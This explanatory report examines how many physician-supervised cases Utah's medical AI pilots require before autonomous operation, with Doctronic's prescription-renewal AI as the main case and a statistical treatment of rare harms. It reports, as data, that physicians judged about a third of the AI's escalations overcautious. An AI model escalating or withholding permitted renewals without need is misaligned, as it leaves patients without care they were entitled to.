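# Supervised early deployment of medical AI: how many physician-overseen cases are enough before autonomous operation

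## What it means to supervise a medical AI for a fixed number of cases

In supervised early deployment, a medical AI handles real patients from the first day, but clinicians check its decisions until it has completed a set number of cases. After that, the checking becomes lighter and the system may act alone. This approach applies to software that takes over a decision a physician would otherwise make, such as whether to renew a prescription.

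A prominent example comes from Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company, and in October 2025 it signed such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires a physician to check the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any renewal goes to a pharmacy.

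A *supervised case* is a live decision that a clinician checks and that counts toward the AI's permission to operate alone. The *threshold* is the number of supervised cases the AI must complete before oversight is reduced. *Autonomous operation* means that the AI's decision takes effect without a clinician approving it first. The right threshold depends on what the supervised cases are for.

### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

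Lisinopril, a common tablet for high blood pressure, can impair the kidneys and raise blood potassium. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes with no warning symptoms. The drug's label, RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026), therefore calls for periodic checks of kidney function and potassium. In Britain, the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service recommends a yearly blood test for patients whose blood pressure treatment is stable, and advises stopping the drug if potassium rises above 6.0 millimoles per litre. *Hypertension Update 2026* (Shen, 2026) lists the same tests as annual in its summary of the current American guideline. According to label data at DrugCentral, 2.2 percent of trial patients who took lisinopril for hypertension had potassium above 5.7 millimoles per litre.

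Suppose a 62-year-old man has taken lisinopril for four years and had his last blood test two years ago. Since then he has switched to a potassium-based salt substitute, which the drug's label lists as a risk factor for high potassium, and his potassium has reached 6.2. He feels well and asks for a 90-day renewal. A physician who knew his potassium level would stop the drug. Renewing it would be a *harmful decision*, which here means an AI decision that would seriously injure a patient if it took effect.

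Under the Doctronic contract, the man first proves his identity through an outside service and photographs his pill bottle. The AI reads the label and checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for any newer dose. It then asks why he takes the drug, how well it works, what side effects he has noticed, what else he takes, and whether he has had the appropriate blood tests. The outcome depends on his answer to that last question. If he misremembers and says yes, the AI cannot detect the error from the pharmacy record. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists creatinine (a marker of kidney function), electrolytes such as potassium, blood pressure trends and new diagnoses among the things that a Surescripts record does not reliably contain.

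Doctronic's drug list includes lisinopril and the diuretic chlorthalidone, although the office wrote in the memorandum that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office later proposed a mandatory blood panel for chlorthalidone.

Suppose the AI decides to renew. The chance of catching the mistake now depends on the stage of oversight.

| Stage | When a clinician checks | Who can stop the error before the man has his tablets |
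|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Before the decision reaches the patient or pharmacy, in every case | Patient, reviewing physician, pharmacist |
| Retrospective review | After the decision has taken effect, in every case | Patient, pharmacist |
| Sampling review | After the decision has taken effect, in a random share of cases | Patient, pharmacist |

Under *prior review*, the physician can notice that no test result is on file and hold the renewal until the man has had his blood drawn. Under *retrospective review*, the physician can notice the same gap, but by then the man may have been taking the new tablets for days. A phone call can still shorten his exposure. Under *sampling review*, which covers 5 to 10 percent of renewals a month in the Doctronic contract, there is at least a 90 percent chance that no physician ever looks at his case.

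Autonomous operation therefore begins when review becomes retrospective, even though a physician still reads every case at that stage. From then on, only the patient and the pharmacist can intervene in time. The patient may ask for a human physician at any point, but this man has no reason to. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and may refer it to a Doctronic physician, but a pharmacist working from a dispensing history has no potassium result either.

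### Why stored records are not enough

Developers usually test a medical AI on past cases first. Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a comparison on 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. But urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medication. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months of live renewals, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the AI got worse, but it does show that a regulator could have learned little about renewals from the urgent-care result.

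A silent trial is an intermediate step. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines it as running an AI inside the real operational systems without affecting patient care. The developer can use it to find out whether the software works with live data and fits the daily work of a clinic. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that most papers reported technical measures of accuracy, and that far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients on site. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025), though, starts from the observation that technical metrics often fail to predict clinical impact.

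A live supervised case adds the patient's side of the exchange. Patients choose to use the service, and those who do may be sicker, busier or less attached to a regular doctor than the patients in an archive. The Utah office cited this unknown self-selection as one reason nobody can yet characterise the safety of AI renewals with confidence. Live patients also answer from memory, whereas in a stored record the blood results are either filled in or visibly blank. In a live case, every step also has to work, from the photograph of the bottle to the physician who receives an escalated case and the pharmacist who fills the order.

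How much reassessment a renewal needs is disputed. The Utah Medical Board (2026) wrote to the office that every refill requires clinical judgment about dose, side effects and interactions. The office replied in its memorandum that, in ordinary practice, a covering clinician often approves a queue of refills with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. That is a fair point about the standard to which an AI should be held. But the office conceded in the same document that past results matter most in long-term illness, and that precise data on how carefully clinicians review ordinary renewals are limited. The supervised cases can show how often the AI and a physician disagree, but finding out whether the AI does better or worse than ordinary review would require measuring ordinary review as well.

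### What the reviewers record

The simplest result of a supervised phase is the *agreement rate*, the share of reviewed AI decisions that the clinician judges right. If a physician reviews 100 renewals and would have issued 91 of them, the agreement rate is 91 percent. The Utah contracts call this concordance. A *pass mark* is the agreement rate or error limit that the system must meet before oversight is reduced, such as 98 percent agreement.

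An *escalation* occurs when the AI hands a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. If the man with the salt substitute had said he could not remember his last blood test, the AI should have escalated his case. During the first five months in Utah, the AI escalated 28 percent of requests, and physicians considered 31 percent of those escalations overcautious. The agreement rate was 91 percent for recommended renewals alone, but it falls to about 85 percent if escalations also count as decisions.

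A *hard stop* is a finding that the AI must escalate. Pregnancy is the obvious hard stop for lisinopril, because the label carries a boxed warning that the drug can injure or kill a developing fetus. For a separate pilot with Legion Health, the Utah Office of AI Policy lists pregnancy, suicidality and signs of mania among the triggers for immediate escalation.

All of these records depend on a reviewer, who may overlook what the AI overlooked. *Reviewer sensitivity* is the share of the AI's harmful decisions that the reviewer recognises. If the AI makes ten harmful decisions and the reviewer recognises seven, reviewer sensitivity is 70 percent, and the other three are recorded as agreements.

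### Three purposes of a supervised phase

A supervised phase protects the first patients, measures how well the system performs, and gives regulators grounds for deciding whether to allow autonomous operation. The same number of cases has to serve all three purposes, but a number that is ample for one can be far too small for another.

Prior review protects patients from the first case, whether the threshold is 20 cases or 2,000, because a physician checks each of the AI's prescriptions before it reaches the pharmacy. How well it protects them depends on how attentively the physician checks. This direct protection ends at the threshold. If the supervised phase lasts 250 cases, patient 251 benefits only if someone learned something from the earlier cases.

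How well a fixed number of cases can measure something depends heavily on how common it is. Reviewing 250 renewals is enough to estimate an agreement rate of 91 percent to within about four percentage points. It is also enough to reveal a clumsy step in the workflow. If one upload in ten fails, the failures will be obvious within the first fifty. Rare harm is much harder to detect with the same number of cases.

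The *upper bound* is the highest rate of harmful decisions still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, here 95 percent and one-sided (only the possibility that the true rate is higher matters). If 250 supervised cases contain no harmful decisions, the upper bound is about 1.2 percent, or one case in 84, because a system with that rate would still produce 250 clean cases about one time in twenty. A clean record is encouraging, but it does not rule out a system that would seriously injure twelve patients in every thousand.

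*Power* is the probability that a study of a given size detects a problem that exists. If the AI makes a harmful decision in one case out of 100, reviewers who miss nothing have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one in 250 cases. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance drops to 22 percent. Power also falls when reviewers miss errors. If they recognise only half of the harmful decisions, power at the one-in-100 rate falls from 92 to about 71 percent.

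Regulators need more than a measurement because they have to act on the results. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence, and promises that pilots will leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". Stopping a pilot takes less evidence than ending its supervision. Three harmful decisions in the first 30 cases would justify stopping it at once, while 30 cases without harmful decisions would justify very little. The source of the evidence also matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the early results came from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

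The purposes of supervision can also conflict, because when physicians prevent injuries, the injury record reveals less about the AI on its own. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy wrote in its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A physician still had to authorise every renewal at that stage, so the absence of incidents reflects the AI and the physicians together. Evidence of what the AI would have done alone has to come from the reviewers' disagreements with it. Doctronic graded those disagreements by medical risk and rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

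### What counts as one case

A threshold of 250 means little unless its unit is specified. The Doctronic contract defined the threshold in patients, while the Legion pilot defines it in requests. The Utah office has since changed the Doctronic rule so that each group of medications must separately reach 250 filled prescriptions.

Counting each request as a case gives the most cases but the least variety among them. Suppose the man also takes hydrochlorothiazide for his blood pressure and metformin for diabetes. He is one patient with three requests, and the safety of all three drugs depends partly on the same missing kidney test. If his kidneys happen to be healthy, all three cases may come out clean through the same luck. Monthly renewals have a similar effect, since one stable patient can supply a dozen cases in a year. The calculations above treat every case as independent, so 250 requests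 from 80 patients provide less information than those calculations assume.

Counting patients removes most of this repetition but still combines all the drugs in one total. The contract lists 192 drugs, so 250 patients taking one drug each would average between one and two patients per drug. Lisinopril would have more because it is commonly prescribed. But even if 15 of the 250 took it, and high potassium were as frequent among them as in the trials, there would be a 72 percent chance that none of the 15 had high potassium. The AI could then finish its supervised phase without encountering the problem that makes lisinopril risky to renew.

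Counting by drug group narrows the gap but takes longer. If the groups were the nine classes in the contract's drug list, requiring 250 cases in each would mean 2,250 supervised cases in all. The cardiovascular class would still include about 40 drugs, from cholesterol tablets to lisinopril, and most of its 250 clean renewals could be for prescriptions that didn't require knowing the patient's potassium level.

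## The Utah pilots and their thresholds of 100, 250 and 1,000

Five companies have agreements with Utah that let an AI take over part of a clinician's work while human review decreases in stages. Doctronic's agreement came first, with thresholds of 250 patients and then another 1,000. A later agreement uses almost the same thresholds. Doctronic's pilot has run long enough to produce results.

### The Doctronic contract

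Doctronic, the Utah Office of AI Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025. The division, which licenses Utah's health workers, agreed not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice while the AI renews prescriptions within the contract's terms. It gave similar relief to the physicians whose names appear on every renewal, including those issued in autonomous operation, which no physician reads before they take effect.

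The thresholds sit in Schedule B, which is Doctronic's own proposal, attached to the contract and binding as part of it. The schedule divides the pilot into three phases:

- Phase One is prior review by a Utah-licensed physician, for the first 250 patients.
- Phase Two is retrospective review, for the next 1,000 patients. The contract sets no deadline for that review.
- Phase Three is sampling review and has no end point. Physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases each quarter and examine the system's overall performance once a year.

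In Phases One and Two, the physician judges whether the renewal was clinically appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, how well it screened for drug interactions, and how well it asked and reasoned about symptoms. A second language model also checks every patient conversation. In Phase Three, most renewals receive only this automated check.

Doctronic must also measure its performance against benchmarks. In Phase One these are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, the agreement rate, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase Two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and Phase Three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The contract sets no numerical target for any of them. It calls for the AI to maintain "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care but doesn't specify whether, for example,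 an agreement rate of 90 percent at patient 250 would pass.

As written, the contract also does not require a good result before Phase Two, which begins with patient 251. For protection, the state relies on its general powers to end the agreement at any time and for any reason, demand a plan to correct problems, and amend the proposal in writing. The Utah Office of AI Policy has since stated in its FAQ that moving to Phase Two requires its approval, and that a pilot cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. The FAQ also says that clinical pilots ordinarily must meet a numerical agreement rate, but Doctronic's contract does not include one, and neither does the FAQ's list of changes to that contract. Officials therefore use their own judgment to decide whether to release Doctronic's AI from prior review, and the public has no figure to check that decision against.

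Each month Doctronic must tell the officials how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each. It must also send excerpts from a random sample of conversations. The reporting on adverse outcomes is weaker, because Doctronic has to report only those it becomes aware of. If a patient goes to hospital and never tells the company, the monthly figures may not include the case.

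### Patients, prescriptions or drug classes

Published accounts differed on the first threshold. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class before the AI handled that class alone. Medical Economics (2026) also gave 250 per drug class and described it as Doctronic's own requirement. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gave the threshold as 250 patients.

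The commentary matches the signed contract, which sets one total of 250 patients for the whole drug list. The state later switched to a separate count of 250 filled prescriptions for each medication group, though the FAQ gives no date for the change. The January reports were wrong about the contract but close to the rule that applies today. Doctronic may have told reporters about a practice that the state added to the agreement afterwards.

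The FAQ describes the old rule as 250 filled prescriptions in total, but the contract counts 250 patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people returning almost at once for a second or third prescription. The pilot would therefore reach 250 prescriptions before it reached 250 patients.

The new rule's count of filled prescriptions is stricter in another respect, because it leaves out escalated requests that don't end in a filled prescription. The contract counts patients "processed through the system", which appears to include those whose requests the AI escalated. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months. At that rate, 250 processed patients with one request each would give physicians only about 180 proposed renewals to check.

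Accounts of the later phases vary too. Fierce Healthcare described Phase Two as a check of 10 percent of cases, but the contract requires a physician to review every decision for 1,000 patients. Fortune (2026) opened its January report by saying that an AI was prescribing in Utah with "no doctor required", although a physician had to approve every renewal at that point.

### The licensing board's call for suspension

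The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physician licensing, learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) describes a tense exchange at the board's March 2026 meeting, which Zach Boyd, director of the Office of AI Policy, attended. Several members objected that Doctronic was refilling prescriptions without seeing the patient, and called this practising medicine without a licence. Some questioned particular drugs on the list, and others asked who would be liable if something went wrong. "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," said Alan Smith, the board's chair. Boyd said that individual physicians could not opt out of the program, because the choice belonged to the patient.

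On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office and recommended that the state suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. The board complained that nobody had consulted it and argued that refills need a physician for safety. One of its reasons was that patients who keep refilling a drug without assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. A case-by-case review can easily miss this, because each renewal may look acceptable by itself while nobody asks whether the drug is still the right one.

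The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the division's director, replied that a physician was reviewing every refill decision in Phase One, so the program was already operating safely at the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot had adopted many of their suggestions. KUER pointed out that the letter did not give those reviewers' overall conclusions. The directors also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, and objected in a footnote that such recommendations should come out of public meetings. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates and escalations as the data came in. The Department of Commerce, which houses both agencies, separately told KUER that the board's concerns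 were "rooted in misperceptions".

The reply is reasonable for Phase One, because a suspension would have prevented few immediate errors while a physician was approving every renewal. But the board was objecting to refills without a physician's judgment, which the later phases are meant to allow. The letter included promises of physician review soon after each prescription in Phase Two and random sampling in Phase Three. It listed "consistent safety" in Phase One as the condition for moving on but did not define the term. The reply also leaves the argument about slow harm largely unanswered, since a Phase One physician who reads the AI's interview has not examined the patient either. To address that problem, the letter included a requirement that patients see a physician, in person or by telehealth, at regular intervals.

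The state has since given the board more influence. The two sides formed a working group, and the office now presents new proposals to it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for a discussion with the board, describes changes to the Doctronic pilot that include outside validation of the reported data, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, and clearer liability terms. The state also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also provoke dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

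### Results from January to September 2026

The state published Doctronic's results for the first five months in May. The percentages are easier to follow as a flow of cases. Out of 1,000 cases at the reported rates:

| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| First physician agrees | about 655 |
| First physician wants more information, second physician sides with the AI | about 43 |
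| Neither physician accepts the renewal on the information gathered | about 22 |
| AI escalates the case | 280 |
| Physician agrees that escalation was appropriate | about 193 |
| Physician considers the escalation overcautious | about 87 |

Besides the 91 percent agreement rate, the state reported that at least one of two physicians accepted 97 percent of recommended renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first had asked for more information. The second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate, although a second physician might have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted.

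In its slides to the board, the state described the result more favourably, saying that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That may be true, and it would be important, because no system can agree with every physician if physicians disagree among themselves. But the published percentages aren't enough to confirm it. To measure how often two physicians agree, both would have to read an ordinary mix of cases, including those the first one accepted.

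The escalation figures show that the system erred towards caution, at least in the physicians' view. In its data sheet, which TechTarget quoted, the office said it was not rushing to reduce this overcaution. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning would change the system that the physicians have been checking, and some patients whom it now escalates would get a renewal instead. The contract provides for regular updates but does not state whether an update restarts the count.

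Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reported how many cases the May percentages were based on. In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER, Salt Lake City's public radio station, published the totals on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, flagged for safety concerns, both physicians disagreed with the AI.

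Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 requests is about a quarter, far below the 72 percent in the May data sheet. The two figures probably have different denominators. If the 72 percent applied to every request, the AI would have recommended nearly 1,700 renewals. Many requests may have ended before the AI reached a clinical decision. The contract describes one such case, in which the software can't match the patient to the prescription label and turns the patient away with an address for technical support. Other patients may have given up during the interview or asked for a drug outside the list. Until the state publishes the number of requests at each step, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to medical caution and how much to failed uploads.

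If physicians reviewed just under 600 renewals, the 13 double disagreements amount to slightly more than 2 percent, close to the 3 percent in the May results. In these cases, the AI would have sent a prescription that two physicians would have held back. The AI's decisions did not necessarily threaten serious injury. A physician may object because a blood test is missing, and the test may later turn out normal.

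Doctronic has publicly cited the 97 percent agreement and the absence of adverse events. Nonalgorithmic notes that these are the company's own figures and that the state is only now reviewing them, with help from 10 volunteer clinicians.

Suppose the AI completed almost 600 renewals by the end of September, and each counted as a filled prescription. About 350 of them would then have come after the old threshold of 250. If the state had approved Phase Two as soon as the AI reached 250, those renewals would have gone to pharmacies before any physician looked at them. If the 13 double disagreements were spread evenly across the renewals, seven or eight would have been among those 350.

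Under the new rule, the same 600 renewals could have taken at most two medication groups past 250, and only if almost all of them fell into those two. Spread evenly over the nine classes in the contract's drug list, they would come to fewer than 67 per class. Bringing all nine classes to the threshold would take 2,250 renewals, or about 34 months at the same monthly pace. The FAQ allows the pilot an initial 12 months and up to two 12-month extensions, so Phase One alone could take up almost all of that time. Phase One would be shorter if the number of renewals grew faster. If the mix of drugs were uneven, some groups would finish Phase One early and others, such as eye drops, much later.

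The pilot was still in Phase One after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. In October 2026, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, reported that a physician still had to approve every recommended renewal before it went to the pharmacy. Origo is a distant source for a Utah regulation, but its report agrees with everything the state had published earlier.

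The pilot's original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The contract required Doctronic to request any extension at least 30 days before the end of the term, and the office to decide before the term expired. The FAQ describes any continuation as a separate decision and does not report one. Nonalgorithmic described the service as available on 19 November, which suggests the pilot has continued.

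### Legion, Nolla, August AI and Expect Fitness

Later agreements are more specific about what an AI must achieve. The table lists the public terms of all five pilots. A dash means only that the accounts used here give no figure.

| Pilot | What the AI does | Prior review | Retrospective review | Sampling review | Condition for less review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions | Originally 250 patients, now 250 filled prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 percent a month | State approval, with no numerical pass mark in the contract |
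| Legion Health | Renews maintenance psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Agreement above 98 percent, then above 99 percent |
| Nolla Health | Assesses acne and prescribes creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10 percent a month | — |
| August AI | Renews drugs for long-term conditions | — | — | — | Written approval from regulators |
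| Expect Fitness | Supports pelvic floor therapy | — | — | — | Written approval from regulators |

Legion Health's pilot uses the same thresholds of 250 and 1,000 as Doctronic's, but it counts requests and covers a narrower set of drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce gives antidepressants for depression and anxiety as the typical case in its summary of the terms. The AI may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or any controlled substance. The AI must have an agreement rate above 98 percent over 250 requests to leave prior review, which allows at most four disagreements. The rate must then exceed 99 percent over the next 1,000 requests, which allows at most nine disagreements.

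Doctronic's published results would fail the Legion test. An agreement rate of 91 percent means about 22 disagreements in 250 recommended renewals, and even the more generous figure of 97 percent means seven or eight. The comparison is imperfect because Doctronic's AI handles a far wider range of drugs, and it is unclear from the state's summary whether Legion's rate will count a second physician's opinion. Still, the same office signed both agreements, and a result that would keep Legion from advancing has no defined consequence for Doctronic.

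Nolla Health's AI makes the first decision to treat, which is a broader task than renewing a prescription. A patient photographs their face with the company's app and fills in a medical history. The software then scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the service opened on 5 October 2026 with eight topical medicines. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches.

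The office acknowledges in its FAQ that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one. Yet Nolla can reach sampling review after 500 patients, against 1,250 under Doctronic's original contract, probably because acne creams do less harm when the AI chooses badly. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, named redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects, and Boyd called acne comparatively low risk in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A smaller threshold makes sense if the risk is lower, but neither of them explained why it should be 100 patients instead of 50 or 200.

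The dispute over Doctronic also affected the Nolla pilot. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved the agreement, and the board will choose the physician who oversees the reviews.

August AI, like Doctronic, will renew existing prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Expect Fitness serves women with urinary incontinence, pelvic pain or pelvic floor problems after childbirth. Its AI may carry out assessments, screen for symptoms and deliver conservative physical therapy exercises. Because it has no prescriptions to count, a supervised case would have to be something such as an assessment or a treatment plan. HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. Doctronic's original contract did not state this requirement explicitly and left the matter to the state's general powers.

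### Where the number 250 came from

The state has given no reason for the threshold of 250 in the documents that set, defended and changed it. The contract contains no sample-size calculation, no assumed rate of harmful decisions and no reference to another field that uses the same figure. The reply to the licensing board explains the phases but not their length. The FAQ entry on medication groups keeps the number but changes what is counted, without explanation.

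The contract shows that the threshold entered the state's rules through Doctronic's proposal, but the company may not have chosen it alone. The state's medical reviewers suggested many changes before launch, and one of them could have proposed or altered the threshold. The office states in its FAQ that applicants may propose benchmarks but that regulators, advised by clinicians, must approve them. The public record doesn't include the reasoning behind the approved threshold.

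Utah has applied the threshold of 250 to different units and different risks. Doctronic's original 250 applied to patients taking any of 192 drugs, its current 250 applies to prescriptions within one group, and Legion's applies to requests for psychiatric drugs. A calculation based on the expected harm in each pilot would be unlikely to give 250 every time. The state more plausibly chose a round number that a small team of physicians could review in a few months. At the average pace of Doctronic's first nine months, the AI would take about four months to complete 250 renewals.

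## What a run of cases without harm shows about rare harms

Utah never explained its choice of 250 cases, but that number limits how rare a harm the supervised phase can rule out. The basic calculation assumes that cases are independent, that each has the same probability of a harmful decision, and that the physician recognises every harmful decision. Real cases don't fully meet these assumptions, so the figures below are close to the best that a given number of cases can provide.

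### The rule of three

If the AI makes a harmful decision with probability p, one case comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 cases, 0.05^(1/250) is 0.9881, which leaves an upper bound of 0.0119, or one case in 84.

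Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to physicians in a 1983 paper. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. The rule is close even at 20 patients, where it gives 15 percent and the exact calculation gives 14 percent.

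| Clean cases | Upper bound | One case in | Rule of three | Harmful decisions per 100,000 renewals at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 34 | 3% | 2,951 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 84 | 1.2% | 1,191 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 167 | 0.6% | 597 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 418 | 0.24% | 239 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,002 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,015 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first four rows match the points at which the Utah pilots reduce their review. Ruling out a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many cases without harm. Developers of driverless cars need to log so many miles for the same reason.

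Splitting the cases into groups weakens the bound for each group, because each bound has to be calculated from that group's cases alone. Suppose Utah's newer rule produced 250 prescriptions without harm in each of nine medication groups. Together, the 2,250 cases would put the upper bound at 0.13 percent for a mix in which the groups are equally common. For eye drops or heart drugs alone, it would still be 1.19 percent. Assuming the worst for all nine groups at once would be a mistake, though, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism.

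The 95 percent confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose another level. After 250 cases without harm, replacing 0.05 with 0.10 in the formula gives 90 percent confidence and an upper bound of 0.92 percent on the rate of harm. Using 0.01 instead gives 99 percent confidence and an upper bound of 1.8 percent.

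Statistical software may report 1.5 percent for the same 250 cases, and GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains why. An ordinary 95 percent interval leaves a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side. When the count is zero, there is no lower side, so the upper limit has 97.5 percent confidence. Researchers sometimes confuse the one-sided and two-sided limits. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* describes 3/n as the limit of a two-sided interval, but that limit is about 3.7/n.

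### The chance of seeing a rare harm

The same formula gives the statistical power of a supervised phase, which is the probability that physicians will see at least one harmful decision. If n cases contain no harmful decisions with probability (1 − p)^n, the power is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Supervised cases | True rate 1 in 100 | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
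| 250 | 92% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1,250 | over 99.9% | 71% | 12% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

If Doctronic makes a harmful decision for 1 in 1,000 patients, the chance of finding at least one is 22 percent in the first 250 patients and rises to 71 percent with the next 1,000 included. But 49 of those 71 percentage points come from the second phase, when physicians review decisions only retrospectively. So if the two phases reveal a harmful decision, there is more than a two-thirds chance that the first one found has already taken effect.

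A clean run also does little to distinguish a safe system from a riskier one. An AI with a true rate of 1 harmful decision per 10,000 cases would complete 250 cases without one 97.5 percent of the time, and an AI with ten times that rate would do so 78 percent of the time. A regulator comparing the two records would usually find no harmful decisions in either.

### An upper bound is not an estimate

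After 250 cases without harm, the upper bound is 1,191 harmful decisions per 100,000 renewals. This bound is not an estimate of how many will occur. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the AI will make about ten harmful decisions in 100,000 renewals.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. Smaller series had higher bounds, so a higher bound did not necessarily mean that the surgeons were more dangerous. Eypasch and colleagues argued that the small series could not support one group of surgeons' claim that keyhole surgery was the method of choice for removing an appendix.

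Treating the bound as an estimate can make a side effect look more common on a drug label than it is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance calls for companies to use the rule of three when they assign a frequency to a side effect found only after the drug went on sale. If nobody in a trial of 1,000 people had the reaction, the calculation gives 3 in 1,000, even if the true figure is 1 in 100,000.

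A high estimate of a test's false-alarm rate can be the less cautious choice, because it can make a serious illness look less likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a screening test for rare metabolic disorders that had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. The probability that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms. It was about 2 percent using the upper bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false-alarm rate, and about 5 percent using the paper's best estimate of 1 in 14,000.

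A regulator could make a similar mistake by comparing a worst-case rate of harm from AI renewals with an average rate of harm to patients who run out of tablets while waiting for a physician. This would bias the comparison against the AI. Deciding whether the AI does more good than harm requires a best estimate of both rates. The upper bound on the AI's rate of harm is more useful for deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to end prior review.

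A count of zero harms also depends on how people looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. In Utah's first phase, a physician judges a renewal when the AI proposes it. If the patient's potassium rises dangerously six weeks later, the case may still be counted as harmless. When the Utah Office of AI Policy announced that it had received no reports of serious incidents in the first three months or so, it did not give the number of renewals, so nobody could calculate an upper bound on the rate of such incidents.

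### When a few harmful decisions appear

The rule of three stops working as soon as physicians find one harmful decision. The general method asks which rate would produce k or fewer harmful decisions in n cases only 5 percent of the time. It adds up the probabilities of every count from 0 to k and solves for p:

sum over i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

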